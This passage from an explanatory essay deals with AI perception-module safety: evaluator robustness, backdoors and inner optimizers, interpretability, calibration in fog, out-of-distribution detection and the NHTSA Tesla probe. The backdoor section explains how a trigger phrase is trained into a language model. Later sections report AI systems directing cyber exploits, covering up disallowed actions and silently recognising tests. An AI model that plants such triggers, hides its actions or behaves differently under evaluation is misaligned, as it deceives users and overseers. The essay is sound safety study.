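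The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the example's bigger flaw is that the epistemic subsystem can't observe the agent's actions. If it could, it could easily tell a delusion box from real success. A module that receives only a picture of a clear road has no grounds to reject it, but it could ignore the picture if it also had a record of the robot covering its own camera. Shah called this a nitpick because the general point about conflicting subsystems still holds. He also doubted that subsystems need long-term goals. A person writing an article, for example, pursues that subgoal for an afternoon, with limited time and familiar methods, and doesn't sacrifice everything else to it.

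Tian and colleagues' results fit Shah's main objection fairly well. Scores based on the predicted images alone could not identify the bad plans, while comparing the images with the planned actions steered the planner away from many of them. But knowing the action helps only if one also understands how it affects the sensors. The vault example is hard because the people judging the video may not understand the actions.

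### Whether a safe agent needs a robust evaluator

The vault's planner searches for whatever the people watching the video will approve of. In several posts in late 2022, among them *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that this kind of design is a mistake. If one part of an agent searches for plans that get high marks from another part, the grader, then the search favours any error that raises a plan's mark. The grader would have to be robust to every plan a superhuman search could find. Turner thought that designers had no realistic chance of building such a grader, and that a safe agent doesn't need one.

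He compared two children. One wants to make plans that his mother would rate highly, so he has a reason to find plans that would fool her. The other cares about working hard and behaving well. This second child still uses his judgement to choose between plans, but he gains nothing by fooling it. Similarly, an agent that really wanted diamonds would consider a plan a failure if it only tricked its diamond detector, and would avoid situations likely to confuse the detector. On this view the agent can tolerate flaws in its judgement, as people do, because it is not searching for them.

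The main reply is that an agent that cares about diamonds still needs some way to tell which plans produce them, and that the optimizer's curse does not require any wish to deceive. The planner in the wall task had no such wish, and the curse arose because it kept the 30 best-looking plans out of 300. An agent with excellent values that compares a million plans using fallible judgement will also tend to choose one it has overrated.

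On Turner's view, a sensible agent does not search that way. Its values influence which plans it thinks of, and if it understands the optimiser's curse, it will distrust plans that look too good. This is plausible for a capable agent, but it requires the agent to know roughly where its own judgement is unreliable. It also requires a training method that produces an agent that values the goal itself rather than a high evaluation, although the two kinds of agent may behave identically while they are being observed.

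Tian and colleagues' experiments provide a small test of whether it is better to search less or to improve the evaluator. On the wall task, stopping the search at its best round gave a success rate of 56 per cent, while the full search with the consistency check reached 76 per cent. Improving the evaluator therefore helped more than searching less. But even with the check, the evaluator was far from able to withstand any search, and about a quarter of the plans still failed. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues also suggest that an evaluator with errors can be useful under a very hard search, provided that large errors become rare fast enough. Turner therefore seems right that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement, but an agent that searches harder than its predecessor still needs new evidence that its evaluator's largest errors are rare enough.

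## What an opaque module might contain

A good test score doesn't rule out that somebody has tampered with a perception module, or that the module pursues an objective of its own. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers compare three vision modules, each of which detects 99 per cent of the vehicles in the test images:

- An honest but limited recogniser has learned to detect vehicles and nothing else. Its mistakes come from gaps in its training data or weaknesses in its design.
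- A recogniser with a hidden trigger works just as well until a particular pattern appears in its input. It then produces an output that somebody chose in advance. Security researchers call this a backdoor.
- An inner optimizer is a learned part that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on. It detects the vehicles in the test because that happens to serve its objective.

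More training images would probably improve the limited recogniser, but they would not necessarily remove a trigger or change an inner optimizer's objective.

A recogniser can contain something like a trigger by accident. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes an image classifier that distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the food around them. Researchers noticed this when they mapped the network's internal activity, and they could then fool it 45 per cent of the time by adding noodles to the corner of a picture. Ordinary tests would have exposed this fault if somebody had thought to photograph noodles next to a frying pan, but a planted trigger can be much harder to think of.

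### Hidden triggers

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains how to plant a backdoor in a language model. In each training example, a user asks a question, such as what the capital of Peru is, and suggests an answer that may be wrong. The model learns to give the right answer regardless. In a fraction of the examples, however, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and trains the model to agree with the user instead. The finished model answers about 88 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, as it would have without the attack, but agrees with nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. To trigger the backdoor, a tester would have to guess the phrase, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases.

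Models that process images have the same weakness. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), a poisoned version of the vision-language model LLaVA scored about as well as the clean version on two standard benchmarks. *State Backdoor* (2026) describes an attack on five models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The trigger was the robot arm's starting position, so searching the images for odd stickers would not have found it. The attack worked more than 90 per cent of the time and did not affect normal performance.

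These experiments show that standard tests miss triggers, but they don't show that every test must miss them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a stronger result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly adds a check based on a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier changes its answer if inconspicuous details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, form a valid signature. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. In a vision module, the attacker could hide the signature in tiny changes to the pixels.

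Someone who can inspect the weights might still find the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction, in which the attacker runs the standard training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can distinguish the result from a clean model, even with access to all the weights and training data. They prove this only for a simple learning method called random Fourier features and for networks with a single hidden layer. The proof does not cover modern vision networks, but it means that no efficient detector can work for every kind of model.

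The theorem also limits what formal proofs can achieve. For any training method that produces classifiers robust to small changes in the input, an attacker could use an undetectable backdoor to create a classifier that seems identical but can be fooled on every input by a small change. An efficient procedure that reliably certified the robust classifier would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out.

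Whether a defender can recover a backdoor's trigger depends partly on how the attacker planted it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The attack works only if the model learns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and irrecoverable.

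The defender still needs examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and may get them only after an accident. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers. So a robot company that trains its own network on public images is better off than one that buys a finished network from a supplier it doesn't trust.

Inspecting a model's internal activity while it runs can help detect a backdoor. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), a detector flagged all 500 triggered prompts given to one vision-language model and raised false alarms on 2.6 per cent of clean prompts. On another model, it caught 92.4 per cent of triggered prompts, with false alarms on about 10 per cent of clean ones. If one prompt in a million contained a trigger, even the lower false-alarm rate would produce about 26,000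 false alarms for every real detection. However, on the first model the method also identified the word responsible in 499 of the 500 cases, so an investigator could look for a word that keeps recurring.

Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that requires no detection, in which the user adds random noise to each input before classifying it. This can neutralise a trigger if the user knows how large the attacker's changes can be, but an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design the trigger to survive it.

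### Inner optimizers

An inner optimizer can arise without an attacker. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

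Training selects a network for its results on the training data, so several objectives can fit equally well. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, where an agent with the wrong objective would competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

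Their account of when training produces such systems is theoretical and predates today's models. Its main argument concerns diversity. Let $P$ be the total optimisation effort that training supplies, $N$ the number of situations that each need a completely different policy, and $x$ the amount of searching the network does for itself in each situation. Building a network that can do this much searching uses up $f(x)$ of the training effort. The total optimisation applied to each situation is then

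$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and $f(x) = x/10$. With five situations, a network that does no searching gets 200 units of optimisation per situation, while one that puts all the training effort into learning to search gets 100. With 100 situations, the network without search gets 10 units per situation and the one with search still gets 100. Learning to search therefore gives more optimisation per situation when there are more than ten situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its numbers don't correspond to anything in real training.

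They list several other conditions that favour inner optimizers. Larger networks can represent more complicated algorithms, and memory lets a network build on intermediate results. A preference for simple solutions helps because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Tasks that require predicting people may also contribute, since people pursue goals and a network that can model this might reuse the same machinery. Penalising computing time should make inner optimizers less likely. Building a search procedure into the system should too, because a learned one would then add less.

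Few of these conditions apply to a frozen image classifier, which no longer learns. $N$ counts situations that need different policies, and although the classifier may have trained on millions of different pictures, the same detectors for edges and wheels are useful in nearly all of them. The classifier passes each image through a fixed number of layers and stores nothing afterwards. Its training rewards correct labels, so planning would use capacity without improving the score. To manipulate the robot, it would also need to represent how the planner responds to its output, and the labels contain no information about that. An agent with a separate planner already has search built in. Hubinger and colleagues likewise say that image classifiers are generally not optimizers.

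A general multimodal model is a much more likely host. It learns from a huge range of text and images, mostly produced by people. It can write out intermediate steps and use them later, which gives it a form of memory. Developers also train such models to complete long tasks, where planning improves the results.

That makes an inner optimizer plausible without showing that any particular model contains one. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. This behaviour could come from an internal search guided by a bad objective or from habits that training happened to reinforce. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal algorithm, so behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right.

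### The state of interpretability

Image classifiers were among the first networks in which researchers identified internal algorithms. Around 2019, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others traced circuits, groups of connected neurons that compute something recognisable, in the image classifier InceptionV1. But one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and they couldn't interpret most neurons in the last layer. They concluded that the network represented unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

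In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that they had misread this evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that both share. He attributes the confusing last layer to design flaws in the network and to weak tools. In versions with a more modern design, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. He also estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function.

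If he is right, engineers may soon be able to find faults like the wok classifier's reliance on noodles by reading the network directly. Progress on language models is harder to measure. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of neurons. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 study.

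Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raises a more serious problem in the same article. One neuron may detect pointed objects and another may detect socks, while the two together may play a part in a dangerous plan. A trigger could also be an unusual combination of neurons that each look harmless. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary.

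The large laboratories have moved away from trying to understand whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year, towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more.

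*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal activations into ordinary language. One language model is trained to describe the activations, and another to reconstruct them from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases where the model had detected that it was being tested but did not mention it. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it, so its test scores may not predict that behaviour. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with independent methods.

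In 2025, Amodei hoped for an MRI scan for models, which would have to work on these large systems. So far, the networks researchers have come closest to fully explaining are small image classifiers, which were unlikely to contain an inner optimizer anyway.

### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, wants to calculate a network's failure rate without waiting for examples of failure. Suppose a module misses a vehicle whenever some internal quantity rises more than six standard deviations above its average. If the quantity follows a bell curve, this happens about once in a billion inputs. A million random tests will almost certainly find no failures, but anyone who knows the curve can calculate the rate without running any tests.

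ARC's estimators apply this idea to whole networks. They start with a description of the possible inputs and work out, layer by layer, how the network's internal values are distributed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of its researchers, reports that for simple networks with bell-curve inputs, this method estimates the network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. That comparison is averaged over random settings of the weights.

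Real modules have trained rather than random weights, and training creates structure that can make the standard estimate badly wrong. ARC wants to detect this structure and use it to correct the estimate. According to the overview, ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial case. Street images are far more complicated than a bell curve, and ARC has spent little time on realistic inputs. ARC also needs a mathematical definition of bad behaviour, which for a perception module brings back the problem of defining a vehicle or a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

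ARC also has to deal with obfuscation. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If this happened to a network's weights, studying them would be hopeless, so ARC plans to monitor training and record new structure as it forms. The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues looks like a hard case for this plan, because the attacker runs the standard algorithm and even publishing the random numbers would not expose the backdoor. Monitoring seems more promising against deception that arises during training, which concerns ARC more than dishonest suppliers do.

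### When one network perceives and acts

On his 2013 scale, Yudkowsky rated learned parts that only inform beliefs as fairly safe. If perception is a separate module, a hidden trigger can only give the planner a false description of the world, which a map or a second sensor may contradict. *StepTrigger* (2026), a study of backdoors in legged robots, similarly contrasts a compromised vision model, which may produce a wrong prediction, with a compromised robot planner, which can choose unsafe waypoints and cause collisions.

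*State Backdoor* attacks models that combine perception and action. The attack's trigger can change a robot arm's movement directly, so there may be no false description for another part of the system to catch. Asking such a network to list the objects it detects would help only if its actions depend on that list. Researchers could test for this dependence by altering the internal activity that represents a bus and checking whether the robot's action changes.

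Yudkowsky's reassurance does not fully apply to a general model just because the model is used only for perception. In the street-crossing study described earlier, a vision-language model rates how safe it is to cross, which counts as informing beliefs on Yudkowsky's scale. But the model had the kind of broad training that favours inner optimizers, and it keeps everything it learned when it is given a narrow job. Designers who want to rely on this reassurance should therefore consider how a module was trained as well as what its output controls. A small classifier trained only on labelled street scenes is safer in this respect, though it will probably cope less well with scenes that its labels don't cover.

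## Whether a module can tell when it is wrong

A planner can handle many perceptual errors safely if the module reports when it is likely to be wrong. The delivery robot can wait, look again or call an operator, but only if the module's reported $p$ falls when the view gets worse. In 2013 Amodei expected a capable AI to understand its module's limitations. The most obvious source of that understanding is the module's own confidence.

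### Calibration

A module is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ are right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

This has to hold for every confidence the module reports, but only on average over some collection of inputs. Suppose a module classifies 10,000 street scenes, 5 per cent of them foggy, and always reports a confidence of either 95 or 80 per cent.

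| Stated confidence | Right in clear weather | Right in fog | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7,400 of 7,600 (97%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 7,600 of 8,000 (95%) |
| 80% | 1,550 of 1,900 (82%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) |

The last column matches the first, so the module is perfectly calibrated over the whole collection. But in fog it is right only half the time, whatever confidence it reports. The overall figures don't show this because there are so many clear scenes, and the module is slightly underconfident in them. When the whole city is foggy, the robot's module will report 95 per cent confidence for most scenes and be wrong about half of them.

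Engineers who think of fog can check calibration in fog separately, but they need labelled foggy scenes to do so. The same problem can also recur within those scenes, for example if the module handles thin fog but not dense fog.

Calibration also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure for this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The module in the table scores 0.66 overall and exactly 0.5 in fog.

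### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, such as the one from Chow's rule. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

If the module in the table declines to answer whenever its confidence is 80 per cent, its coverage falls from 100 to 80 per cent and its error rate falls from 8 to 5 per cent. In fog, its coverage also falls to 80 per cent, but half of its remaining answers are still wrong. Declining reduces the error rate only to the extent that the module's confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and in fog it is no lower.

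### Experiments in fog and darkness

Real models can behave much like the module in the table. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs, using a physical model that fades distant objects more than near ones. Across eight levels of fog, visibility fell from 250 metres to just under 2. They marked one object in each photograph with a red box and asked five small vision-language models to choose its name from four options.

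Accuracy fell sharply over a narrow range of visibility. It was halfway between its clear-weather value and chance at 12 to 16 metres, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in about a second. Four of the five models had been confident on the clear images. In the densest fog, these four did no better than chance, but each still gave its chosen answer an average probability between 0.68 and 0.84. When the prompt asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, the averages ranged from 61 to 100. The fifth model was underconfident throughout, and its internal confidence fell with its accuracy.

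Fauzan and Surya define the blind spot as the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance, divided by the visibility at which confidence has. For the four confident models, this ratio was at least 6.2. The exact value is unknown because their confidence had not fallen that far even in the thickest fog tested.

The models did have information about the fog. When the list of answers included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", they began choosing it slightly before their accuracy had fallen halfway. When the extra option was "I don't know", one model's refusals lagged behind its loss of accuracy. An explicit option therefore seems a better safeguard than a confidence score, but someone has to anticipate why the model might be unable to tell and write that reason into the option. An option that mentions unclear images would probably not help with a clean pane of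 glass, because the image itself would be clear.

The experiment also casts doubt on ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark of corrupted images. Fauzan and Surya found that its five levels of fog are equivalent to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres, and none of these levels changed the models' accuracy by more than five percentage points. A module could therefore pass at the highest level without being tested in the kind of fog in which it fails. The distances in metres depend on an estimated depth scale that nobody has checked for these photographs, but the ratio of 6.2 does not depend on that scale.

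Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found a similar failure. Two small models identified the dish in 100 food photographs, again from four options. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways, including blur, glare and low light, each at three strengths. One of the models, Qwen2-VL, stated an average confidence of 0.87 to 0.90 in every condition. The average probability it gave the words it generated was usually a much better guide to whether its answer was right. Under strong glare, when it got 13 per cent of the answers wrong, this probability had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for the stated confidence.

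In severe darkness, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99 to 22 per cent, about the same as guessing. Its internal confidence fell by only 0.06 and no longer separated right answers from wrong ones clearly better than chance. The other model failed in the same way. The samples are small, and Qwen2-VL made only one mistake on the undamaged images, so its AUROC there, which measures this separation, depends on a single answer. But the collapse in darkness is far too large to be sampling error.

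Ferdous also tried recalibrating the model with a correction fitted to clean images. This nearly eliminated the gap between confidence and accuracy in several mild conditions, but in severe darkness it widened the gap from 0.65 to 0.76. Ferdous recommends checking image quality separately before the image reaches the model.

People can also lose their sight without noticing. The neurologist Gabriel Anton described such cases in the 1890s. In Anton syndrome, damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, often from a stroke, leaves a patient blind although the eyes still work. The patient denies being blind, describes things that are not there, and may blame poor lighting after walking into furniture. Most people with this kind of blindness do realise that they can't see, so noticing the loss seems to depend on something more than the loss. The parallel with neural networks is loose,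 but it suggests that designers should treat perceiving the world and detecting a failure of perception as separate functions, and test both.

### Language models' estimates of their own ability

An agent that operates a computer has to judge whether it can do a task, as well as whether it has read the screen correctly. Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked language models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, 2025). All the models were overconfident, but most predicted success better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

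On tasks with many steps, several of the most advanced models became more overconfident as they went along. The compounding errors described earlier make this worse, because the agent grows more confident while its mistakes may be accumulating. After failures, some models became less overconfident and made significantly better decisions, but others did not.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too optimistic. The models erred much like the robot that calculates correctly from a wrong value of $p$.

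Training can improve these estimates. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to solve a problem or seek help. Because the training can change what a model can solve, they compared each model's self-assessment with its ability after training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, gave a better combination of accurate self-assessment and preserved ability than training on example answers. The skill also carried over to the unfamiliar settings they tried, though no set of experiments can cover every setting a deployed agent will meet.

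### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Confidence in an answer is different from familiarity with the input. A robot's detector might be very sure that an electric scooter is a bicycle, while a separate check could still notice that no training image looked quite like it. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and a typical method has three steps:

1. Give each image a score for how familiar it is. The score might be the network's highest class probability, or the distance between the image's internal representation and those of the nearest training images.
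2. Compute the score for familiar images that the network did not train on, and choose a threshold that, say, 95 per cent of them pass.
3. In use, flag any image that fails the threshold, so that the planner can slow down or ask for help.

The second step fixes the false alarm rate at 5 per cent as long as conditions stay the same, but not the rate of missed detections, because the engineers have no representative sample of unfamiliar scenes. They can test the method on photographs of food or aquariums, but a street robot will more often meet scenes that differ only slightly from its training data.

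Fog is a difficult case because it thickens gradually, so there is no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images.

### Two worlds with the same image

Some errors escape every such check. Suppose the robot's camera produces exactly the same image whether the way ahead is open or blocked by a clean pane of glass, like those at the bus shelters in Chicago. The module computes both its answer and its self-report from that image, so both are the same in either case.

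If the module answers "clear", it is right in the first world and wrong in the second. A self-report of "this answer is right" is then false in the second world, and "this answer is wrong" is false in the first. The same is true if the module answers "blocked", with the worlds swapped. So when there are only two possible answers, the self-report is always false in one of the two worlds. A larger network would not change this, and neither would a second network that checks the first using only the same image.

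A module can do better by reporting a probability. If open space lies behind 99.9 per cent of such images, a confidence of 99.9 per cent is calibrated. But that share isn't visible in the image. The module has to learn it from labelled examples, and it can differ from place to place. Suppose the share is $r_1$ in one city and $r_2$ in another. Whatever confidence $c$ the module reports for this image,

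$$|c - r_1| + |c - r_2| \ge |r_1 - r_2|$$

so $c$ is wrong by at least half the difference in one of the cities. If $r_1$ is 99.9 per cent and $r_2$ is 90 per cent, the error is at least 4.95 percentage points in one of them. The robot needs to recognise a risk of 0.1 per cent, so an error that size makes the number useless to it.

The argument applies only to images that the module can't tell apart even in principle. A foggy image looks different from a clear one, so a module can in principle report that it can't see, even if it can't tell whether there is a bus in the fog. Many ordinary mistakes are also detectable in principle, because the image contains information that the network fails to use. The models that chose "too unclear" in Fauzan and Surya's experiment show that modules can still improve before this limit matters.

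### The limits of learning what is unfamiliar

In learning theory, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study a learner that trains only on familiar examples and must then sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* proves that, in several settings, no method can approach the best achievable error for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, even with unlimited training data.

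One obstacle is that the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can overlap, so both can produce the same input. This is another case of two worlds with the same image, since the input is familiar in one and unfamiliar in the other. A detector can avoid rejecting familiar inputs by accepting everything, or avoid accepting unfamiliar ones by rejecting everything, but it cannot avoid both mistakes where the distributions overlap. The best compromise depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs will be and how they are distributed, and the training data contain no information about either.

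*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the longer version of the paper, proves that even without the overlap, detectors of limited complexity still can't learn the task in general, under mild conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends this to detectors of any complexity. However many examples the learner collects, infinitely many pairs of distributions could have produced them, so in this version the two worlds share a training set. A gap between the training examples may contain familiar inputs that the sample missed, or it may contain the unfamiliar ones.

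For a common type of neural network, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the theorem is little reassurance in practice.

A module can learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones under stronger assumptions. One sufficient assumption is that some minimum distance separates the two sets. Another is that the sets don't overlap, even if they lie close together, and the probability density of either one changes smoothly enough. Even then, no fixed number of examples is enough for every case unless there is also a limit on how widely the familiar inputs can spread.

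Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data happen to have such helpful properties. That is plausible, but it is also a reason for caution, because the distance assumption holds for a benchmark that pairs street scenes with very different pictures but not for a street where fog is slowly thickening. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

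### Estimating errors by comparing independent views

A system that can't check a single view against the truth may still learn how often it is wrong by comparing several views. Steinhardt argued in 2013 against treating a black box's output as beyond question. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) later gave a method for estimating a model's error rate in new conditions without any labels from those conditions. The method requires three views of each scene whose errors are independent given the correct label.

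A simple case shows how it works. Suppose three detectors each report "clear" or "blocked", and detector $i$ is right with probability $\alpha_i$ whichever is true. If their errors are independent, detectors $i$ and $j$ agree with probability

$$A_{ij} = \alpha_i \alpha_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)$$

Let $a_i = 2\alpha_i - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses. The equation then simplifies to $2A_{ij} - 1 = a_i a_j$. Each pair of detectors gives one such equation, and combining the three gives

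$$a_1^2 = \frac{(2A_{12} - 1)(2A_{13} - 1)}{2A_{23} - 1}$$

The right-hand side contains only rates of agreement, which the system can measure without knowing any correct answers. Suppose detectors 1 and 2 agree 86 per cent of the time, 1 and 3 agree 81.5 per cent, and 2 and 3 agree 78 per cent. Then $a_1^2 = 0.72 \times 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81$, so $a_1$ is 0.9 and detector 1 is right 95 per cent of the time.

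The equation has a second solution, $a_1 = -0.9$, in which detector 1 is right only 5 per cent of the time. If all three detectors reversed their labels, they would agree exactly as often. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a model that learns to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, after which the two digits swap meanings. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal the swap, so a user has to assume that the detectors are still right more often than wrong. Three detectors are necessary because two would give only one equation for two unknown accuracies.

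The full method also handles many labels, error rates that differ between labels, and graded confidence. To test it, Steinhardt and Liang made composite images of handwritten digits by interleaving the pixels of three different examples of the same digit, which guaranteed independent views. They trained a model on ordinary composites and tested it on progressively dimmer ones, and the method accurately estimated the model's error rate.

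Real sensors are not guaranteed to fail independently. Suppose three camera-based detectors are all right in 90 per cent of frames and all wrong in the rest, because the same glare affects each of them. They always agree, so the formula gives each an accuracy of 100 per cent. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason, and it raises the estimated accuracy when the detectors deserve less trust. Steinhardt and Liang call the assumption of three independent views the most restrictive part of their framework. The method also estimates an average over many scenes, and it needs a lot of data when one of the labels is rare, as "blocked" usually is for a street robot.

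A more common approach is to train several networks for the same task and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This assumes that the networks make different mistakes where they lack evidence. If they learned from the same images, they will probably share many of their mistakes, and all of them will miss a clean pane of glass. Disagreement is therefore much better evidence of a problem than agreement is of safety.

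With a second kind of sensor, two worlds that produce identical images may no longer produce identical observations, so the argument's premise can fail. An ultrasonic sensor gets an echo from glass that a camera can't see, and radar works in fog that blocks the camera's view. Waiting to see what happens can also tell the two worlds apart, provided the outcome doesn't destroy the robot. The second sensor helps only if it responds to the difference and keeps working when the first one fails, unlike the backup sensors on one of the Chicago robots. If the sensors' readings conflict, the system also has to decide which to rely on, or at least stop while it finds out.

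### Tesla's detection of degraded cameras

US investigators are examining whether a widely used Tesla driving system can detect when its cameras have become unreliable. The system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and introduced software that is supposed to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver.

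The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026 the suspected defect was narrower and closer to the question of whether a system can tell when it is wrong. NHTSA's 2026 summary, under the same title, describes it as a failure to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately.

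By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In these, the detection or the warning again failed, and FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. So the perception failure and the failure to detect it occurred together, as they did in Ferdous's experiments in the dark.

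Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated software. It also suspects that Tesla's data and labelling problems caused crashes to be underreported.

The nine crashes can't show how often the software works, because they exclude drives on which it gave a timely warning. If there were many such drives, these failures would look less typical, though they would still be serious. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the missing figures, including the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the detector. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise, and how long it takes to recognise the others after they come into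 view.

Several of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms. The agency asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes caused more missed detections. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The alert's design matters because detecting fog in time helps little if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

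NHTSA has also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the changes in the detection software and to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. Tesla says a technique called direct photon counting solves the problem of glare, and NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim. Even if the technique works as described, it can't recover light that fog or dust has kept from reaching the camera.

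NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, extending it to about 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. Tesla had until 12 August to answer the request, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including the one about the radar document (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Answers about unrecognised conditions and the detector's error counts were still due in August. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

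## Whether experience exposes perceptual errors

An agent may learn from later events that its perception module was wrong, even if the module can't detect its own errors. A robot that mistakes a pane of glass for open space will predict that it can drive on, and the collision will show that the prediction was false. Yudkowsky relied on this kind of correction in 2013 when he said he wasn't afraid of failures in an AI's model of the world. Steinhardt asked him why he thought values were so much more fragile than beliefs.

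### Beliefs and values

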